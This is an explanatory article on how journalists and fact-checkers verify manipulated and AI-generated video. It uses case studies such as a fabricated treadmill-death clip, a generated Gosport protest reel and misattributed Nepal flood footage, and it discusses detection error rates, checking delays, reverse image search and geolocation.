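# Verifying manipulated and AI-generated video: what must be checked beyond the claim

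## Claim, footage and the checks a video needs

Video verification means checking whether footage is what its publisher says it is, and whether it supports the claims people make about it. Journalists, fact-checking organisations, human rights investigators and forensic examiners do this work. Video has been manipulated for about as long as it has been editable. Engineers cut and spliced tape by hand in the 1950s, and all-digital editing arrived in the 1980s. The word "deepfake" dates from 2017, when an amateur programmer using that name put celebrities' faces into pornographic films. Software that generates whole scenes from a written description has since become cheap and common.

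Much of verifying a video is ordinary fact-checking. In *Multimodal Automated Fact-Checking*, Akhtar, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2023) sorted 9,255 claims that fact-checkers had examined, and found video in about 8% of them and images in another 20%. Their count predates the current video generators, so the shares may well differ today. A checker can compare a written claim with records such as statistics, court files or transcripts. Footage raises further questions that those records may not be enough to resolve, starting with whether a camera recorded it at all.

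### One clip and its questions

On 16 November 2026 a TikTok account posted a 77-second video about a woman's death on a faulty treadmill and a gym that had to pay £500,000. The central clip, five seconds long, shows a woman on a treadmill stumbling backwards and falling out of an open window. A narrator with a British accent calls her Sienna and says that she had opened the window without permission, that the machine suddenly sped up, and that she fell from the third floor. The rest of the video shows reporters, courtrooms and police cars.

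Before anyone can rate this video, a checker has to establish:

- what the post asserts (at least that a woman died this way, that the machine malfunctioned, that her name was Sienna, and that the gym had to pay £500,000)
- whether such a death happened, and where and when
- whether the five seconds show that death, some other event, or no event
- whether the woman in the picture is the woman who died
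- whether anyone has cut, mirrored, slowed or dubbed the material
- whether a camera recorded it at all
- where the file came from, and how old the oldest copy is

The fact-checking site Lead Stories worked through most of this list in its *Fact Check* of 19 November 2026. There was a real death on 18 June 2024, when Fathiya Nur Eka Rahma fell from a gym window in Pontianak, Indonesia, and a CCTV camera caught a blurry, partly blocked view of the fall. In July 2025 the district court there announced a settlement of 225 million rupiah (about £9,400), and that September a court press release said the gym's owner had been found guilty and given a suspended one-year sentence. So the TikTok post gave the wrong name, implied the wrong country and misstated the sum by a factor of more than fifty.

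The clip is AI-generated and shows a clear, invented view of an accident that the real camera recorded poorly. Lead Stories found no copy older than mid-November 2026. The TikTok version was a mirror image, with the treadmills facing left, while a wider copy posted on X a day earlier had them facing right. Three AI-detection tools found no sign of generation in the clip, but the visual differences between it and the real CCTV footage showed that it was generated.

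### Claim, authenticity and provenance

A claim is a statement about the world that a video makes or that people use the video to support. It can be made through speech, captions, on-screen text or editing. A cut can make a claim without words. In *When Seeing Is Not Believing*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a clash at a protest that looks like unprovoked violence once the moment that triggered it is removed.

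Footage is authentic if it is what its publisher presents it as. Authenticity requires context, identity and integrity to all hold. Context is the event, place, time and sequence the footage really belongs to. Identity is who the people seen and heard really are. Integrity means that the sound and pictures have not been changed in ways that alter what a viewer would conclude.

Provenance is the record of where a file came from and what people and software have done to it. It is evidence about whether footage is authentic, but authentic footage can lack this record.

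An invented example shows how these checks differ. On 2 March a resident films the mayor of a small town outside the library, telling a crowd, "We will keep it open if the county pays its share." Someone posts the untouched file in November as the mayor's answer to a budget cut in October. The speaker is correctly identified and the sound is unaltered, but the context is false. Someone else posts it on 2 March with the right place and date but names the speaker as the leader of the opposition, so only the identity is wrong. A third person cuts the clip after the word "open", and it fails on integrity because the cut makes a conditional promise unconditional. If the full clip instead reaches a newsroom through six messaging groups with no name or date attached, its provenance is lost, but it is still authentic. If the mayor also tells the crowd that the library had 90,000 visitors last year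 when it had 40,000, the claim is false even though the footage is sound in every respect.

Wholly generated clips and staged scenes are harder to fit to these definitions. A wholly generated clip has no original for anyone to have altered, so a checker who looks only for tampering could correctly report none and still miss that the clip was generated. Such a clip fails on context because it belongs to no event. *Best Practices for Digital Video Authentication*, consensus guidance for forensic examiners from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), points out that a file can come straight from the camera while the people in it are acting out a script. The provenance and integrity of that file are sound, but its context is false if someone presents the scene as a real event.

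Forensic examiners use some of these words differently, which causes confusion when newsrooms read laboratory reports. *Best Practices for Maintaining the Integrity of Digital Images and Digital Video*, from the imaging group SWGIT, defines integrity as being complete and unaltered from the moment of acquisition. Examiners can test this with a hash, a short string that software computes from a file's contents. Matching hashes show that a copy is identical to the original file, but, as SWGIT's *Best Practices for Image Authentication* notes, they cannot show that the scene is true. Under this strict definition, a clip loses its integrity as soon as a platform re-encodes it, so nearly everything on social media would fail. Under the looser definition, integrity depends on whether the change matters to the viewer. Mirroring a clip is usually harmless in that sense, but not if the dispute is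 about which hand held the knife. SWGDE also uses "contextualization" for the study of a file's history, which is called provenance above.

### Four combinations

A claim can be true or false, and the footage with it authentic or not, so there are four cases.

| | Authentic footage | Inauthentic footage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True claim | The full library clip, as evidence that the mayor made a conditional promise | A generated crowd, as illustration of protests that did take place in Gosport |
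| False claim | The full library clip, as evidence that the library had 90,000 visitors | The generated treadmill clip, as evidence that a gym had to pay £500,000 |

A clip from November 2026 is an example of the top right cell, which is the least intuitive. On 8 November the Facebook account UK Today posted a reel of a crowd with British flags chanting "Deport", under a headline about hundreds gathering for a migration protest in Gosport, a town on England's south coast. There had been protests against immigration in the town. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) of 13 November cites one on 25 October, and Hits Radio's *Migrants head to Kent for processing after protesters gathered in Gosport* carries a Press Association report of a crowd of more than 100 on a night when lifeboats brought in people from a dinghy. The headline is therefore roughly true, depending on which night is meant and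 whose count is used, although neither article establishes that there was a new protest on the day of the post.

The footage shows none of this. Lead Stories noticed a second shop sign reading "Teso" beside the correct "Tesco" one, a phone that appears in a man's hand and then vanishes, and the sound of more people clapping than the video shows. Two detection tools classed the reel as AI-generated, and an image search found no matching pictures from established news outlets. The last lines of the account's caption, below the headline and a question to readers, described the reel as an AI illustration and not actual footage.

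That disclaimer complicates the case. If authenticity depends on how the publisher presents the footage, the same file can be authentic in one post and inauthentic in another. On that view, readers who finished the caption were not deceived, because they saw a labelled illustration. Readers who saw only the headline and pictures, or who received a copy without the caption, saw no label.

Each claim in a video needs its own verdict, and so does the footage, because a single rating would mislead. If the Gosport post is rated "true", readers will take an invented crowd and chant as a record of how the protesters behaved, and if it is rated "fake", some will conclude that there was no protest. The problem is worse for the treadmill video, because its generated pictures accompany both a true claim (a woman died in a fall from a gym treadmill) and a false one (the £500,000).

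Researchers have taken a similar approach. Akhtar and colleagues assess separately whether the content is manipulated, whether it is out of context, and whether the claim is true. They explicitly include correct claims presented with manipulated content to gain credibility. The dataset in *From Manipulation to Mistrust* (2026) labels each short video with the mechanism of deception (AI-generated, tampered with, out of context) as well as "real" or "fake". The added label is an improvement, though it is not obvious whether the Gosport reel should be labelled "real" or "fake".

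The two answers merge when the claim is about the footage itself. A post that reads "this is Gosport last night" is true exactly when the context is right. The table therefore works only for claims about the world beyond the clip. Denials of authenticity are also claims about footage, as when a politician falsely calls a genuine recording a deepfake. *MMMMM* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2026) lists denial of authenticity among the categories of an earlier scheme for misleading images. Around 2020, Sam Gregory of the human rights group WITNESS was already warning in *How to think about deepfakes and emerging manipulation technologies* that such denials were becoming more common, so that showing a video to be genuine matters as much as exposing a fake.

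### What a video file contains

The way video is stored affects what a checker can learn from the file itself. SWGDE's *Technical Overview of Digital Video Files* (2026) describes a file such as an MP4 as a container that holds one or more picture streams, zero or more sound streams, and metadata (descriptive text such as the recording time, frame rate, camera model or GPS coordinates). Because sound and pictures are separate streams, someone can replace the soundtrack without changing any frames.

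Metadata is weak evidence. SWGDE notes that video has no common metadata standard, as still photographs do, and that anyone can change the fields without affecting playback, so an examiner should never rely on metadata alone.

Video footage is almost always compressed. One second of uncompressed high-definition video, at 1920 by 1080 pixels, three bytes a pixel and 30 frames a second, takes about 187 megabytes. Lossless compression, which preserves everything, roughly halves that. Cameras and platforms therefore use lossy compression, which permanently discards some information. Within each frame, the encoder (the compression software) divides the picture into small blocks, evens out similar values inside each block, and keeps less detail about colour than about brightness. It also saves space by using the similarity between neighbouring frames. It stores a complete picture, called an I-frame,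 only occasionally. Between I-frames it stores P-frames, which record changes from earlier frames, and B-frames, which it fills in using both earlier and later frames.

Most frames in an ordinary clip are partly reconstructed, using similar-looking areas from a neighbouring frame. SWGDE warns that small changes can be lost in this process. In heavily compressed video, a flickering coat button is therefore poor evidence of AI generation, and a whole phone vanishing from a hand is better evidence.

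Platforms shrink and recompress uploaded videos aggressively to save bandwidth and storage (*Bridging the Gap*, 2025), and each round of lossy encoding discards more information. Liu, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Perception Gap*, measured real uploads to six platforms. In their profiles, X, Instagram, WeChat and RedNote deliver at most 720 lines at 30 frames a second, WhatsApp 720 lines at 60, and TikTok 1080 lines at 60. A 4K phone video uploaded to X keeps about a ninth of its pixels. Each time someone downloads and reposts a clip, it goes through this again with different settings.

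Re-encoding removes the faint traces first. One detector that Liu and colleagues tested had a 93% chance of scoring a random fake above a random genuine clip, but after five re-encodings that chance was close to 50%. Recompression can be a sign that someone opened a file in an editor and saved it again, but after an upload every clip carries that sign, including genuine ones. The noise pattern that could tie a recording to a particular camera also fades. The details a person can see and hear survive best, such as buildings, signs, weather, words and the order of events.

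### The main kinds of manipulation

Some manipulations leave every frame genuine. A false caption links real footage to the wrong event, place, date or person, so the pictures themselves show no sign of manipulation. A selective cut removes part of a recording so that the rest means something else, as with the mayor's condition. Yu and colleagues also describe reordering, which can make a victim's retaliation look like the first blow, and splicing, which combines pieces of unrelated videos to create a false story or exaggerate a real disaster. Changing the speed of a video needs only basic software. Slowed speech can make a speaker sound drunk, and a sped-up gesture can look like a slap. Akhtar and colleagues class speed changes as "cheap fakes", manipulated content made with simple and widely available tools.

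Other methods replace part of a real recording. A face swap puts one person's face on another's body and leaves the body, the room and often the voice unchanged, so the person shown is wrong, though the place and time may be right. Lip-sync keeps the real person but redraws the mouth to fit new words, which often come from a voice clone, synthetic speech made to sound like a particular person. A voice clone can also be added to unaltered footage, which is easiest when the speaker's mouth is out of view. All of these are deepfakes, meaning synthetic footage that imitates a particular person's face, body or voice.

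A local edit adds, removes or replaces an object, or changes the conditions of a scene. Gregory mentions turning a summer video into a winter one, which would mislead anyone trying to date it by the weather. The rest of the frame stays genuine, so a checker who matches the street to a map will find the correct location and may not check further.

In full generation, a model produces every frame from a written description or a starting picture. Liu and colleagues made some of their test fakes by giving a model the first frame of a real video and a caption describing it, then having the model generate the rest. This is also a practical way to re-create a real event. Real footage can also contain generated stretches. The Gosport reel is synthetic footage but not a deepfake, since nobody has suggested that it imitates a particular person.

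One post can combine several of these methods. The treadmill post had a generated clip, a mirrored picture, a false name and a false sum, and finding any one of them would not have revealed the others.

### The likelihood ratio

Few findings about a video are conclusive, so a checker needs a way to judge how far each one should move an opinion. The likelihood ratio does this. It is how much more probable a finding is if one explanation is true than if its rival is. Multiply the odds before the finding by the ratio, and the result is the odds after it:

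$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{finding if synthetic})}{P(\text{finding if genuine})}$$

Suppose one in ten clips of a certain kind is synthetic, so the odds that a clip is synthetic are 1 to 9, and a detector called WaveRep flags one. In tests by Liu and colleagues, WaveRep flagged 11.9% of the fakes and 0.5% of the genuine clips, a ratio of about 24. Multiplying the odds by 24 gives 24 to 9, which raises the probability that the clip is synthetic from 10% to 73%. There is still more than one chance in four that it is genuine. The ratio is also uncertain, because WaveRep flagged so few genuine clips that the margin of error on the 0.5% allows a ratio anywhere from about 15 to about 60.

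A detector that catches more fakes can be less useful if it also flags more genuine clips. In the same tests, a detector called D3 flagged 74% of the fakes but also 44% of the genuine clips. That is a ratio of 1.7, so a flag from D3 raises a 10% probability that a clip is fake to only 16%.

The rule also applies when a tool does not flag a clip. WaveRep passes 88.1% of fakes and 99.5% of genuine clips, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.89 and lowers the probability that a clip is fake from 10% to 9%. The three tools that found nothing in the treadmill clip have their own error rates, but a negative result from any tool that misses most fakes is hardly evidence. The mismatch with the CCTV recording was much stronger evidence, because a genuine video of that fall in that gym would be very unlikely to show such a mismatch.

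## Why checking a video is slow

Someone had to find the accident in Indonesia, starting from a British narrator and the wrong name, before comparing the treadmill clip with the CCTV footage. Lead Stories published its check three days after the TikTok post. For the Gosport reel, the delay was five days. Such delays are common, and many of their causes existed before generated video.

### One clip on a fact-checker's desk

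On 26 August 2026, flash floods and mudslides struck Nepal. The debris reached the valley floor at about 8:30 a.m., and the first misattributed video was online by lunchtime, according to Climate Fact Checks' *How To Tell If A Disaster Video Is AI-Generated Or Fake*. *Water dam collapse did not cause Nepal Tibet flood*, by the Philippine fact-checking organisation VERA Files, examines a Facebook clip that blamed the flood on a collapsed dam. Checking a clip like this involves roughly eight tasks, some of which can't start until others are finished.

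| Step | Has to wait for |
| --- | --- |
| Save the video, the caption and the address of the post | nothing |
| Write down what the post claims | the saved copy |
| Look for the earliest upload | the saved copy |
| Compare the claims with records | the written claims |
| Check place, people, sound and pictures | the saved copy, and preferably the earliest upload |
| Contact the people shown or accused | the written claims and a provisional identification |
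| Ask outside experts | the best copy anyone has found |
| Write and edit the verdict | every answer that could change it |

Saving the post comes first because the uploader or the platform can delete it at any moment, and the caption may be evidence, as the Gosport disclaimer was. The claim and the footage can then be checked independently. VERA Files compared the claim with information from the US Geological Survey, which pointed to a glacial collapse. It also sent the footage to the Deepfakes Analysis Unit of the India-based Trusted Information Alliance, which ran five detection tools on it and examined it by eye.

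The search for the earliest upload is worth starting early because it can end a check. In CyberPeace's *Two Old Videos Falsely Linked to Devastating Floods in Nepal*, a copy posted on 30 June showed that another viral clip had nothing to do with a flood in August. Finding out what the clip did show took longer, and led through a full version from January 2024 to a news report from three days earlier. But when footage passes a test, a checker still has to examine context, identity and integrity before calling it genuine.

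The time from start to finish is roughly

$$T = t_{\text{save}} + t_{\text{claims}} + \max(t_1, t_2, \dots) + t_{\text{verdict}}$$

where $t_1, t_2, \dots$ are the checks that run side by side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that saving the post and listing its claims takes one hour, searching the records two, matching the location three, and writing and editing another three, while an outside laboratory needs 24 hours to reply. The newsroom does nine hours of work, but the verdict comes out after 28. A second reporter would barely change that, whereas a faster laboratory would.

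Publishing before the slower checks are finished is risky. *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes*, in the Columbia Journalism Review, opens with the explosion at Gaza City's Al-Ahli Arab Hospital complex on 17 October 2023. Bystanders' videos showed the fire and the damage but not who was responsible, and news organisations drew conflicting conclusions from the same footage. The Associated Press amended its visual investigation after new videos came out, though its broader assessment stayed the same, and the New York Times later acknowledged problems with its early coverage (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *When seeing is no longer believing*).

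### Writing down the claim

This step was easy for the dam clip, because "a dam collapse caused the flood" is simple to state and look up, but it is harder with speech. *When Misinformation Speaks and Converses* (Chun, Zhang and Lee, 2026) argues that fact-checking methods built for written text fail on podcasts, voice notes and live streams. Most of its reasons also apply to video of people talking.

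One reason is that speakers build a claim together. Suppose a podcast host asks whether the council had known about the cracks in the dam since May, and the guest replies that she sent the email herself. Neither has said that the council ignored a warning, but listeners will conclude that it did. The checker has to put the claim into words and decide how strong to make it. "The council received an email in May" is easy to check but may miss the point. "The council knew the dam would fail" is closer to the point, but the guest can fairly reply that she never said it.

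Claims can also build up over months, so a checker who takes one episode at a time sees only part of the change. Chun and colleagues trace how *The Joe Rogan Experience* moved from a suggestion in April 2021 that young, healthy people might not need a COVID-19 vaccine to guests' claims in December that the vaccines were ineffective or harmful.

Tone matters too, since people who read sarcasm without hearing it often take it literally. A cut between shots can also imply a claim, as when a video goes from a minister signing a contract to a flooded village. That claim won't appear in a transcript, so somebody has to put it into words before anyone can check it.

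Chun and colleagues measured how much context helps software check claims. They used 1,000 two-speaker dialogues, about ten hours of audio, in which annotators had marked 3,368 claims as worth checking. That is one every 11 seconds, which is probably denser than ordinary talk but suggests how much a checker has to leave out. The model was given only transcript text, covering either the 15 seconds before each claim or the whole dialogue. It correctly ranked a random pair of one true and one false claim 74% of the time with the short context and 79% with the full one.

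When the researchers shuffled the other turns in the full dialogue, the figure fell to 78%, which they take as a sign that order and pacing carry information. The drop is small, and because the model received no audio, the test bears only on order. The gain from the full dialogue is more useful. If people benefit in the same way, a checker needs to hear the whole conversation to judge one remark in it.

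### What fact-checkers report about the work

*Show Me the Work* (Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein, 2025) is based on interviews with ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents. The interviews were held in English over Zoom in June and July 2024 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers coded the transcripts for recurring themes and found no new ones after the eighth interview. The interviews show which steps hold up the work, but they covered fact-checking in general, and ten people's accounts of their own work can't establish an average time per check.

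Finding claims and deciding which to pursue takes a lot of time, and software helps most at this stage. The better tools cost money, and a Nigerian journalist said his organisation could not afford them. Gathering evidence is slow because the interviewees insist on primary sources such as court documents, official statistics or the person who made the claim. When no record exists, they write to officials or academics and wait for a reply. Three of the ten interviewees had abandoned claims for lack of information.

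Tools for analysing footage save less time than one might expect. Each does a single job, and many work badly in languages other than English or with African accents. Five of the ten described running the same material through several AI tools or looking for a better copy, partly because the tools give a score without a reason. One asked what the difference between 65 and 74 per cent confidence was supposed to mean. A Polish fact-checker avoids paid AI-recognition tools so readers can repeat her checks.

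Sign-off then adds to the delay. At one Polish organisation the whole team has to agree before an article goes out, and an American journalist recalled redoing the fact-check about seven times as drafts of a story changed. This part of the delay is quality control, and faster software would not remove it. Henk van Ess, a specialist in open-source investigation, estimates in Poynter (2026) that 60 to 70% of visual forensics is human work.

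In interviews between November 2021 and March 2022, 15 specialists in visual misinformation, most of them from Germany, Britain and the United States, described deepfakes as a problem for the future. Real videos with false captions disrupted their work far more. One recalled how night-time footage of a military training exercise reappears whenever a war starts. Some watched a clip up to 100 times to find a telling detail, such as a badge on a uniform or a kind of tree.

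Those interviews predate today's video generators, and AI now accounts for more of fact-checkers' work. At the British organisation Full Fact, AI-related checks rose from 8% to 24% of output. But the old complaint still applies. Climate Fact Checks reviewed the checks on the Nepal floods and found that most of the fabrications were not AI-generated.

### The Deepfakes Rapid Response Force

Few fact-checking teams have a forensic laboratory. The human rights group WITNESS launched the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force in March 2023 to help (anlen and Wojciak, 2025, *TRIED*). It connects journalists, fact-checkers and civil society groups with media forensics specialists. The pilot drew on about 40 research and commercial experts, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN).

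A journalist or fact-checker submits a file and a question to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force. Its experts run their detection tools, interpret the output and send back an analysis. The force does not try to handle everything, and its *Expression of interest* form for would-be contributors and forensic experts describes its cases as some of the most difficult.

It is hard to say how long an answer takes. WITNESS promises "timely" analysis on its *Deepfake Rapid Response Force* page but gives no number of hours. The cases suggest that the time varies a great deal. A suspected AI video of the president of the Philippines taking cocaine was too poor in quality for the tools to be useful, and some of the experts decline such cases. In June 2025 the force received a clip of a strike on a Tehran street that someone had filmed from a monitor playing CCTV footage.

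*Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection* (Wojciak and anlen, 2025) describes a Bolivian case in which one team cloned a businessman's voice to compare the clone with a leaked recording. Even obvious fakes take expert time. A video of Burkina Faso's leader, Ibrahim Traoré, had clear signs of manipulation, but fact-checkers still asked for an in-depth analysis they could show their readers. Wojciak and anlen report that proving footage is genuine is far harder because it takes deeper technical work and knowledge of the place.

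Results from outside specialists can also conflict. For another Nepal flood clip, in The Quint's *AI-generated video of flood park shared as real visuals of Nepal floods*, the Deepfakes Analysis Unit got scores of 90% or more for "AI-generated" from three tools. A fourth tool combines eight detectors, of which three flagged the clip and four cleared it. The Quint called the clip AI-generated, which is probably right, but a person had to weigh the conflicting results first.

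In September 2026, WITNESS set up its first regional force, in Brazil, ahead of the October elections. WITNESS's *Reality Check* illustrates the workload with findings from the fact-checking organisation Aos Fatos, which had already found at least 50 TikTok videos of invented voters talking about two presidential candidates. Together, the videos had millions of views.

### How late corrections arrive

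Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how long it takes to check a video, or of the delay between a video's spread and its correction. The available figures cover claims of all kinds and measure different intervals.

The most careful figures are from Wack, Duskin and Hodel (2024), in *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach*. They searched Google for fact-checks of 135 false, misleading or unsupported stories that circulated on Twitter (now X) around the 2022 US midterm elections, and found checks for 63 of them (47%). For those 63, the median first check appeared four days after the story did and three days after its peak. By then users had written 79% of the posts about it. Posts that linked to a check made up 1.2% of the posts about the stories.

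The four days are counted from the first post, so they include the time fact-checkers took to find the story and decide to pursue it, as well as the time they spent checking it. The 47% may be somewhat low, because Wack and colleagues counted only articles that used the term "fact-check" and came from outlets with high ratings for credibility and neutrality.

Other measurements range from hours to months:

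- *Hoaxy* (2016) found a lag of about 13 hours between the sharing of false news and the sharing of fact-checks, from a small sample of aggregate data.
- *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) looked at about 30,000 health-related Community Notes, the corrections that users of X write and vote on. The median first note came 10.4 hours after the post, and voting took another 7.2 hours. But 87.9% of notes never gathered enough votes to get a rating at all.
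- *Specious Sites* (2023) followed stories on unreliable websites and found that they typically spread for one to two months before a reputable site checked them.

Much of this spread must come from differences in when each study starts timing and what it counts as a story. Checking a video could take longer than any of these figures suggest, because it requires checks that a written claim does not. It could also be faster in some cases, because a single image search can expose a recycled clip. The three- and five-day gaps at Lead Stories are consistent with the median that Wack and colleagues found, but two cases are too few to show whether video usually takes longer.

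### Will fakes always outpace checks?

A pessimist could conclude from this that fakes will always have the advantage over checks, and that the advantage will grow as video becomes easier to generate. Fakes take little effort to make and a lot to check, and most of the audience has seen the clip before a check can be ready.

Evidence supports each premise. Poynter's *Bystander video is driving the biggest stories in America* describes how its writer used the video generator Sora to make a realistic doorbell-camera video of a masked attacker in a few minutes. Checking a video takes at least several hours and usually involves several people. The 79% figure is a very direct measure of early spread, though it counts posts rather than viewers.

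The conclusion is too strong all the same. It treats every fake as a new job, and as a job worth doing. The hours of checking that a desk needs each week are closer to

$$H = N \cdot w \cdot \big[(1-r)\,c + r\,s\big]$$

where $N$ is the number of doubtful clips in circulation, $w$ the share that matter enough to check, $r$ the share of those that somebody has checked before, $c$ the hours for a new check and $s$ the hours needed to match a clip to an old one. Take 1,000 clips, of which 5% matter and 60% of those are repeats, with eight hours for a new check and half an hour for a match (all invented numbers). The desk needs 175 hours, or four to five full-time people. Checking all 1,000 from scratch would take 8,000 hours.

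**Shared databases** raise $r$. They work well for recycled footage such as the training-exercise video, which needs debunking only once. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026), on deepfakes in Sudan, discusses tiplines, accounts where people forward suspicious messages and can be connected with existing checks, but notes that a tipline cannot go beyond those checks. This limit makes generated clips a problem. If the number of clips that matter rises from 50 to 100 and all the extra ones are new, the desk in the example needs 575 hours, more than three times as many as before.

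**Recurring templates** lower $c$. Chun and colleagues cite research on misleading WhatsApp voice notes that follow a set pattern, with a greeting, a claim to inside knowledge, an emotional appeal, one central falsehood and a request to act. A checker who knows the pattern can go straight to the falsehood. The invented Brazilian voters appeared in simulated street interviews and testimonials, so checkers who have exposed a few know what to look for in the rest. A template is only grounds for suspicion, because a frightened person with a true warning might record much the same message.

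**Selection** lowers $w$ and probably weakens the argument most, because most fakes reach few people and do little damage. During the violent protests in Nepal in September 2025, NepalFactCheck.org checked five claims in two days, choosing those most likely to set off violence, according to Poynter's *In the absence of truth misinformation becomes harmful*. One was old footage presented as an attack on the Pashupatinath Temple. *'Debunk-It-Yourself'* (Sharevski, Vander Loop and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 14 health professionals who rebut TikTok videos and found that they also chose videos by expected harm, or because other users asked.

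Fact-checkers as a whole probably don't select this well. In Wack and colleagues' data, the stories that spread fastest were only slightly more likely to be checked (54%, against 47% overall). The type of claim mattered more. Fact-checkers checked all nine stories about statistically improbable results but only 6 of the 32 about voters being kept from voting, perhaps because numbers are easier to refute than first-person accounts.

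Fact-checkers also duplicated a lot of work. Wack and colleagues found 164 checks of the 63 stories, 101 more than one per story, while 72 other stories had none. Some of the duplicates were surely useful as independent confirmation, and some of the 72 may have been impossible to check. Even so, the same staff could have covered more stories with better coordination.

Selection and templates make the workload manageable, but a new clip in the first hours of a disaster will still usually spread faster than anyone can check it. Only matching a clip to older material can be fast enough to keep up, and someone still has to look for the match. One of the videos in Alt News' *Nepal floods unrelated videos of past disasters AI visuals falsely viral* showed a flood in the Indian state of Uttarakhand. An image search led straight to the same footage, which the Times of India had posted on Instagram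 in August 2025, but the post with the false caption had more than 5.8 million views by the time Alt News published.

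## Context: does real footage show what it is said to show?

The Uttarakhand flood video was real footage of the wrong event, and so are many of the clips that reach fact-checkers. On 28 October 2026 a high-speed train ran into the back of a stationary one at Urda in Spain, killing at least 68 people. The same day an account on X posted a video of passengers lurching in a railway carriage and claimed that one of them had recorded it seconds before the derailment. Lead Stories traced the video to a Facebook post of 2 February 2020, in which a passenger complained that the train from Huelva to Madrid had swayed the whole way (*Video Does NOT Show Moments Before 2026 Train Crash In Urda, Spain*, 2026).

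Someone had added a caption, but the passengers, the carriage and the swaying were real, so the clip fails on context, not integrity.

In 2018, most misleading videos were real footage presented as something else, according to Denis Teyssou of the news agency AFP, quoted in a Poynter guide to debunking (2018). Such videos are still common. In October 2026, people shared footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates and claimed it showed a strike on Israel (Full Fact, *Video of 2020 market fire in UAE reshared as strike on Israel*, 2026).

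### Searching with still frames

Reverse image search takes a picture and looks for copies of it, or similar pictures, online. The usual search engines accept stills and not video, so a checker has to choose frames. DW Innovation, part of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, describes the routine in *Video Verification Step by Step*:

1. Watch the clip at least twice, then step through it frame by frame and save several frames.
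2. Submit them to more than one search engine, such as Google, Yandex and TinEye.
3. If nothing turns up, crop the frames to a distinctive part and search again.
4. Flip the frames left to right and repeat, because people mirror videos to hide them from this kind of search.

For example, flipping would have been worth trying on the TikTok copy of the treadmill clip. It also makes sense to take at least one sharp frame from each shot, since the shots may come from different videos, and to crop out any text the uploader added. In *Perception, Understanding and Reasoning*, Cui, Qi and colleagues (2025) distinguish original footage from what the uploader added to it, which is easier to manipulate. They note that AI models usually treat both as equally credible. Someone who searches for the caption makes the same mistake.

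Image search often fails to find the original of a manipulated video. Yu and colleagues tested it on EVID-Bench, their collection of 222 manipulated videos made from YouTube footage. They submitted 16 frames from each video to Google Lens, checked the first ten results for each frame, and found the original for only 26% of the videos. Text searches, written by an AI model that had looked at the frames, found up to 60%, with at most six candidate videos each. Lens probably missed so many because search engines don't reliably index the frames inside a video, though it can match a frame that also served as a thumbnail or cover picture. The opening frame and the most dramatic one are therefore probably good choices for an image search, and a text search using a plain description of the scene in the local language is also worth trying.

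A search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a clip is new. Suppose a checker thinks a clip is equally likely to be recycled or new. An image search with a 26% success rate finds nothing for 74% of recycled clips and for all new ones, so finding nothing lowers the probability that the clip is recycled only from 50% to 43%. If a word search with a 60% success rate found nothing, the probability would fall from 50% to 29%. An unedited clip is probably easier to find than the videos in EVID-Bench, which would make finding nothing somewhat stronger evidence that the clip is new.

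### The earliest and the longest version

If a copy of a clip predates an event, the clip can't show that event, as with the old video that people linked to the Nepal floods. In November 2026, a video of fast-moving red lights circulated as footage of a suspected drone incident on the 13th at RAF Lakenheath, an air base in Suffolk. Full Fact's *Video of red lights in the sky predates suspected drone incident* (2026) rates that claim false because the video had been online since at least 31 May. A clip of lights in the sky has few other details to check.

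The same reasoning applies to AI-generated footage. Lead Stories' *Old Video Does NOT Show Iranian Attack On U.S. Aircraft Carrier* (2026) examines an AI-generated clip that someone posted as footage of an attack on 3 November 2026. The clip had already been online for months, which was enough to refute the date whether or not the footage was real.

Even if the oldest copy anyone can find dates from the day after the event, the clip may predate the event, because someone may have kept it on a phone for years or earlier copies may have disappeared. Upload times can also mislead when a post and an event are only hours apart, because platforms and viewers may be in different time zones. Amnesty International's YouTube DataViewer gives the exact upload time for YouTube videos.

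The earliest copy often also explains the footage. The Urda clip's original post named the train and route, gave the passenger's complaint, and included two videos, of 20 and 12 seconds. Comments can also help. The fact-checking organisation Africa Check describes an Instagram video that supposedly showed someone cooking human body parts. The comments made clear that the parts were film props.

A checker should look for the longest version of a video as well as the earliest, because they may not be the same. A viewer can post ten seconds of a live broadcast within minutes, while the broadcaster puts the full recording online the next day. The longer version may contain a title, a voiceover or an establishing shot that identifies the scene. Africa Check describes a video that people shared in 2016 as Spanish police setting dogs on migrants. It came from a South African current affairs programme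 and showed South African police doing this to Malawian migrants in 1998.

### Matching the place

When no older copy turns up, a checker may be able to work out where the video was filmed from what is visible in it, which investigators call geolocation. Signs, the language on them, number plates, plants and building styles narrow down the region. The checker then picks a candidate place and compares fixed features in the video with maps, satellite images and street-level photographs. If the camera pans, joining several frames into a panorama helps because it shows the features' relative positions.

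The arrangement of features is better evidence than any single feature. Suppose the library clip shows a church tower directly behind a lamp post. The camera must have been on the line that runs through both on a map. If a chimney also lines up with the corner of the library, that gives a second line, and the camera was where the two lines cross. If that point is somewhere the camera could not have been, such as inside a pond, the place or one of the features has been misidentified. The checker also has to look at the date of the map imagery, since a building missing from it may have been built later.

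A striking landmark can mislead people and software about a location. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* describes a 2025 test in which Bellingcat, a group that investigates with publicly available material, asked 24 AI models to locate its own holiday photos. One photo showed a hotel and a Ferris wheel at Noordwijk, on the Dutch coast. Only Google's AI Mode named Noordwijk. Many of the older models picked Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, although that wheel is on a pier and the one in the photo was behind dunes.

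Models have improved a great deal at this since. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), the AI company Anthropic tested several on 6,000 Flickr photos, without search tools or location data. The best, Mythos Preview, had a median error of 37 km. The top players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess locations from street imagery, have a median error of 151 km, though on different pictures. Mythos Preview placed 23.7% of the photos within 1 km, but a checker usually needs the right street. The model's answer is therefore best used as a candidate place, which the checker then compares with the features in the footage.

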